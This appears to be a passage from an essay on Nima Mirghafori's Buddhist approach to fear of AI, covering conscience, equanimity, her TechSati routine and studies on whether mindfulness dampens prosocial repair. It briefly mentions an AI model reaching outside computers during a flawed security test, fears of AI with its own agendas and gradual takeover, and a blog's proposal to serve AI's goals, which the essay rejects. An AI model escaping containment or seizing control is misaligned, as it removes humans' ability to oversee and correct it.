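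She uses the first step to dismiss fear of AGI and the second to turn fear of existing AI into action. Her method therefore depends on getting the first step right, and on redoing it as the technology changes. In 2024 she told Nervig that people should understand AI for what it is, "a very smart search engine". That was a loose description of a chatbot even then, and it doesn't fit an agent that gets into other people's computers. But someone can follow her method without accepting that description, and with better information they might keep some of the fear of AGI that she wants them to drop.

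### The fear worth keeping

The fear that keeps people from doing wrong has two parts, which the Pali texts of Theravada Buddhism call *hiri* and *ottappa*. In 2019 Mirghafori translated them as fear of moral remorse and fear of disesteem. Her 2025 essay describes them more gently, with hiri as an inner sense of conscience and ottappa as a wise concern for consequences, including the thought that "others might see". An old commentary illustrates the difference with an iron rod that is smeared with dung at one end and red-hot at the other. Hiri is like the disgust that stops someone from touching the dung, and ottappa is like the fear of being burned.

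Mirghafori illustrates them with a traditional story about four people who are asked to kill a chicken. The first does it. The second refuses because someone is watching, the third because the chicken can see, and the fourth because "they can see themselves". She thinks the fourth person's kind of integrity matters most online, where people are often anonymous and act fast. It also matters in an AI company, where an engineer who discovers that a hiring program passes over women may be the only person who knows.

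Both qualities work before the act. The texts treat remorse afterwards quite differently, and list it with restlessness among the hindrances to meditation.

Mirghafori cites an article by Giuliano Giustarini in the Journal of Indian Philosophy to explain how fear can be both useful and something to outgrow. Giustarini argues that stirring up fear (*bhaya*) and then letting it go and fostering fearlessness (*abhaya*) are "two essential steps of the same process". *Bhaya* can mean a danger as well as the feeling of being afraid, which helps explain how the two steps fit together. A person may need to be frightened into noticing a danger, and can then go on seeing it clearly after the fright has passed. The *Visuddhimagga*, a fifth-century manual of Theravada practice, illustrates this with a man looking at three pits of burning charcoal by a city gate. He knows that anyone who falls in will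 suffer badly, but he isn't afraid.

In another early text, the discourse on fear and dread, the Buddha recalls spending nights in frightening places before his awakening. If he became afraid while walking, he kept walking until he had overcome the fear. He also says that people whose conduct is impure bring fear on themselves in such places. On that view, people whose fear of doing wrong leads them to act better will have less to be afraid of.

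The danger these texts describe is mostly the suffering that comes from craving and rebirth, and the way out is liberation. Mirghafori applies the same sequence to AI, a public problem. That is reasonable for a Buddhist teacher, but a clear conscience won't protect anyone from a faulty program that somebody else released, so in her version fearlessness has to come with political effort.

### Equanimity and its imitation

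Equanimity, *upekkha* in Pali, is the last of four attitudes that Buddhists cultivate toward all beings, after loving-kindness, compassion and gladness at other people's good fortune. According to the *Visuddhimagga*, it consists of seeing beings as equal and quiets both resentment and approval. Meditators who follow the manual develop the other three first.

It also warns that each attitude has a "near enemy", a fault that is easily mistaken for it. For equanimity, this is the indifference of someone who doesn't understand what is in front of them. A person who stays steady while following the news about AI may look just like one who hasn't followed it. Equanimity's "far enemies", greed and resentment, are easy to tell apart from it.

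Mirghafori has spoken about equanimity and AI together, but the only written record of what she said is a heading in the show notes for Deep Transformation. According to the notes, she is passionate about bringing equanimity to the issue. The segment starts at 52:42 and lasts less than two minutes.

She said more four months later on Return on Intelligence, though she was talking about leadership in general. She compared a steady leader to a large toy doll with sand in its base, which rights itself when knocked over but would stay down if the sand were in its head. By sand in the base she means awareness of the body, kindness, and a connection to one's values, practised until they are there when bad news arrives. She said that "of course we will lose it" and that the skill is in regaining our balance.

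In the same interview she objected to the Western picture of mindfulness as sitting cross-legged with closed eyes. She said that in the Buddhist sources mindfulness is always both internal and external, so a mindful person also watches other people and what is happening around them. This matters for AI because people need to look outward to notice problems such as a face detector that misses dark-skinned people.

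She asks people making a decision about AI to imagine looking back on it from their deathbed, with death a week or a month away rather than decades. They then ask whether the choice was wise, kind and compassionate, and whether it benefited others as well as themselves. The test is good at exposing bad motives, since few people expect to die wishing they had pursued another quarter of growth, but it is less good at exposing honest oversights, such as unrepresentative training pictures. That is why her demands for representative data and outside accountability can't be left to personal ethics.

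### TechSati, step by step

In a 2025 essay, Mirghafori turns this advice into a routine for using screens. She calls it TechSati, from *sati*, the Pali word for mindfulness, and presents it as a discourse the Buddha might give today.

The practice starts with the body. Someone at a computer notices their feet on the floor, their hands on the keyboard and their weight on the chair. This steadies attention and helps them notice distress early, because a clenched jaw or a racing heart often comes before a person realises they are upset. The next step is to notice feeling tone (*vedana*), which is whether an experience is pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. People scroll to get more of what is pleasant, react irritably to what is unpleasant and drift off when an experience is neutral.

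She then poses two questions, "Is what I'm doing wise?" and "Is what I'm doing kind?" The first is about what the action will lead to, and the second is about how it will affect the user and whoever receives it. She advises anyone in doubt to stop and move away from the screen. For everyday use she offers the acronym S.T.O.P.: stop, take a breath, observe the body and thoughts, and proceed.

Suppose a man sees the headline "AI escapes from lab" on his phone late at night and is about to forward it to his family with the words "We're finished".

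- He stops with his thumb over the button and takes a breath.
- He notices that his chest is tight and the feeling is unpleasant. He also notices that sending the message would bring some relief.
- He asks whether forwarding it is wise, and realises that he has read only the headline. The article says that a model reached outside computers during a security test because someone had set the test up wrongly. That is still worrying, but it is a different worry.
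- He asks whether it is kind, and remembers that his twelve-year-old niece is in the group.
- He proceeds by not sending it. The next morning he writes to his representative to ask who checks how companies run such tests.

The routine helps him respond better to the headline without telling him that he has nothing to fear. But the letter to his representative comes from the 2019 essay. TechSati ends with "proceed" and leaves the rest to him. The practical suggestions in the 2025 essay are all personal, such as taking three breaths before unlocking a phone, setting a timer on a draining app, or bowing to the device at the end. She calls mindfulness a form of "resistance" to a world built to capture attention, but she doesn't mention voting there, or the laws and standards she praised in 2019. A reader who knew only this essay could become much calmer about technology without trying to change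 how companies make it.

### Whether calm weakens the will to act

Critics of mindfulness have a more general version of that worry. Unpleasant feelings often motivate people to put things right, so a technique that removes those feelings may also make people less likely to act.

Andrew Hafenbrack, Matthew LaPalme and Isabelle Solal tested this with guilt in eight experiments on more than 1,400 people, published as *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation* (2021). In the first, participants wrote either about something that made them feel guilty or about the previous day. They then listened to an eight-minute recording that told them either to focus on their breathing or to let their minds wander. Those who focused on their breathing felt less guilty, whichever subject they had written about.

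In two of the other experiments, according to the University of Washington's *Mindfulness meditation can reduce guilt, leading to unintended negative social consequences* (2022), participants recalled wronging someone and then divided an imaginary $100 among a birthday gift for that person, a charity for flood victims and themselves. Those who had meditated gave the wronged person about 17 percent less, and the researchers traced the difference to reduced guilt.

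In the last experiment, some participants again focused on their breathing, while the others practised loving-kindness meditation, picturing other people and wishing them happiness and freedom from suffering. The loving-kindness group had stronger intentions to contact the person they had harmed, apologise and make up. The researchers attributed this to more attention to others and more feelings of love. LaPalme suggests that loving-kindness may relieve stress without making people less willing to repair the harm. He may be right, but the experiment had no group that didn't meditate, so it can't show whether loving-kindness fully preserves that willingness or only reduces it less than breathing meditation does.

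In *Minding Your Own Business?*, Michael Poulin and colleagues report two experiments in which the effect of mindfulness depended on how people saw themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *When “Om” Sounds Like “I’m”* describes both in detail. In the first, 366 students did a 15-minute mindfulness meditation or a control exercise, read about a charity for poor people in rural areas, and then could stuff envelopes for it. In the control group, whether people saw themselves as independent or interdependent made little difference. Among the meditators, the interdependent ones stuffed 17 percent more envelopes and the independent ones 15 percent fewer.

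In the second experiment, the researchers nudged 325 people toward one outlook or the other by having them click on every "we" or every "I" in a passage. After meditating, those who had clicked on "we" were 40 percent more likely to volunteer to contact donors, and those who had clicked on "I" were 33 percent less likely. Mindful reports that 70 percent of the whole sample declined to volunteer, so if three in ten would have volunteered without meditating, a fall of 33 percent leaves two in ten. Psychologists have had trouble repeating many results that depend on such slight prompts, so the first experiment is stronger evidence.

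Research on mindfulness more broadly doesn't show that it makes people selfish. *Does Mindfulness Training Without Explicit Ethics-Based Instruction Promote Prosocial Behaviors?* (2020), a meta-analysis covering 3,100 people, found that even training with no ethical teaching increased helpful acts by about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. But *When it really counts* found in two studies that people who were more mindful by temperament were no more helpful when helping was real. Overall, the evidence supports a fairly narrow warning about people who use breathing exercises to feel better about a harm they ought to repair.

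Mirghafori's teaching contains a good reply, because it combines calm with ethics. She asks whether an action is kind as well as wise, tells leaders to look beyond "me, me, me", and treats conscience as something to strengthen. This is close to what helped in the two sets of experiments, which was goodwill in one and a sense of connection in the other. Adding ethical teaching needn't make the practice less calming. Chen (2017) had 621 people do six days of either secular mindfulness, mindfulness with teaching on non-harm and interdependence, or control exercises, and both kinds of mindfulness reduced stress.

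The reply works for her full teaching but less well for S.T.O.P., which is the easiest of her recommendations to remember and the closest to the breathing exercise that Hafenbrack and colleagues warn about. S.T.O.P. includes a breath and a look inward, but none of its four letters stands for the question about kindness. Someone who has just shipped a biased program and uses S.T.O.P. to calm down may be doing what the critics fear.

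None of these experiments tested her advice or measured fear of AI. They mostly concerned guilt about past wrongs or small favours to a charity, minutes after participants heard a short recording. Fear of what a company may do next year is a different emotion from guilt, and far removed from doing a charity a small favour. Researchers have begun to take an interest in it, though. The University of Virginia's Contemplative Sciences Center scheduled a symposium, *AI Anxiety + Human Flourishing*, for 18 and 19 November 2026, with a poll of young adults and a session on contemplative practices that might help them. The symposium was also meant to lead to an undergraduate course on AI anxiety.

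### How other Buddhists have responded

Many Buddhists who have thought about AI are more alarmed than Mirghafori. *What 100+ Buddhists Think About AI*, a 2025 report, draws on interviews with more than a hundred teachers, monastics, researchers and technologists. Nearly all were concerned, ranging from "cautious worry to deep alarm". Some share her priorities. One teacher in the Insight tradition, to which her own centres belong, was most terrified by the concentration of money and power. Others fear risks that she plays down. A Zen priest was "freaked out" by the thought of AI systems with their own agendas, and a neuroscientist who teaches meditation thought a gradual takeover likely. The interviewers admit that they mostly reached English speakers already engaged with technology or social issues, so the report can't establish how common each view is, but it does show that long practice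 doesn't always lead people to her view of AGI.

A contributor to The Digital Orientalist's *Buddhism and AI* (2026) has moved from excitement about AI as a scholarly tool to "active rejection". TechSati, by contrast, is a way to keep using technology deliberately.

Soryu Forall, a Zen monk, devotes his monastery in Vermont, the Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE), to addressing the danger. Simonsen reports in *Buddhism, Monasteries and Existential Threats with Soryu Forall* that Forall teaches that ethics begins with protecting life on Earth from destruction, and that he wants his community to help create AI that cares for all life. In November 2026 the Greek magazine LiFO reported that the group had gone viral after he warned that AI threatens human consciousness. Forall and Mirghafori both start from ethics, but he puts extinction first, while she wants people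 to worry about it less.

His monastery is also in dispute. In an open letter, *The High Control Dynamics at MAPLE*, Kyle Hubbard accuses it of controlling its residents too closely. Goldenberg, who has lived there for more than five years, defends it in *The Case for MAPLE* (2026), calling the criticisms "spurious or confused" and arguing that the monastery does neglected work on existential risk.

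At the other extreme is *AI Apocalypse and the Buddha*, a blog post by a traveller who was staying at the Buddha's birthplace in Nepal and does not identify as a Buddhist. The writer tells readers to face the possibility of extinction and give up both hope and control, since "hope is the greatest enemy". The writer insists that this is not a call to inaction and that people may still do safety research or try to change policy, so long as they don't "fight". One reader replied that this was "extraordinarily bad advice for the current moment in history", because the outcome was still open and called for maximum effort.

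Mirghafori would probably accept the post's point that people can work hard without being driven by dread. But the post also proposes that humanity accept AI's superiority from the outset and make itself useful to AI's goals. That is a decision about who should be in charge, and serenity is not a reason to make it. Mirghafori thinks people are still in charge and advises them to act accordingly.
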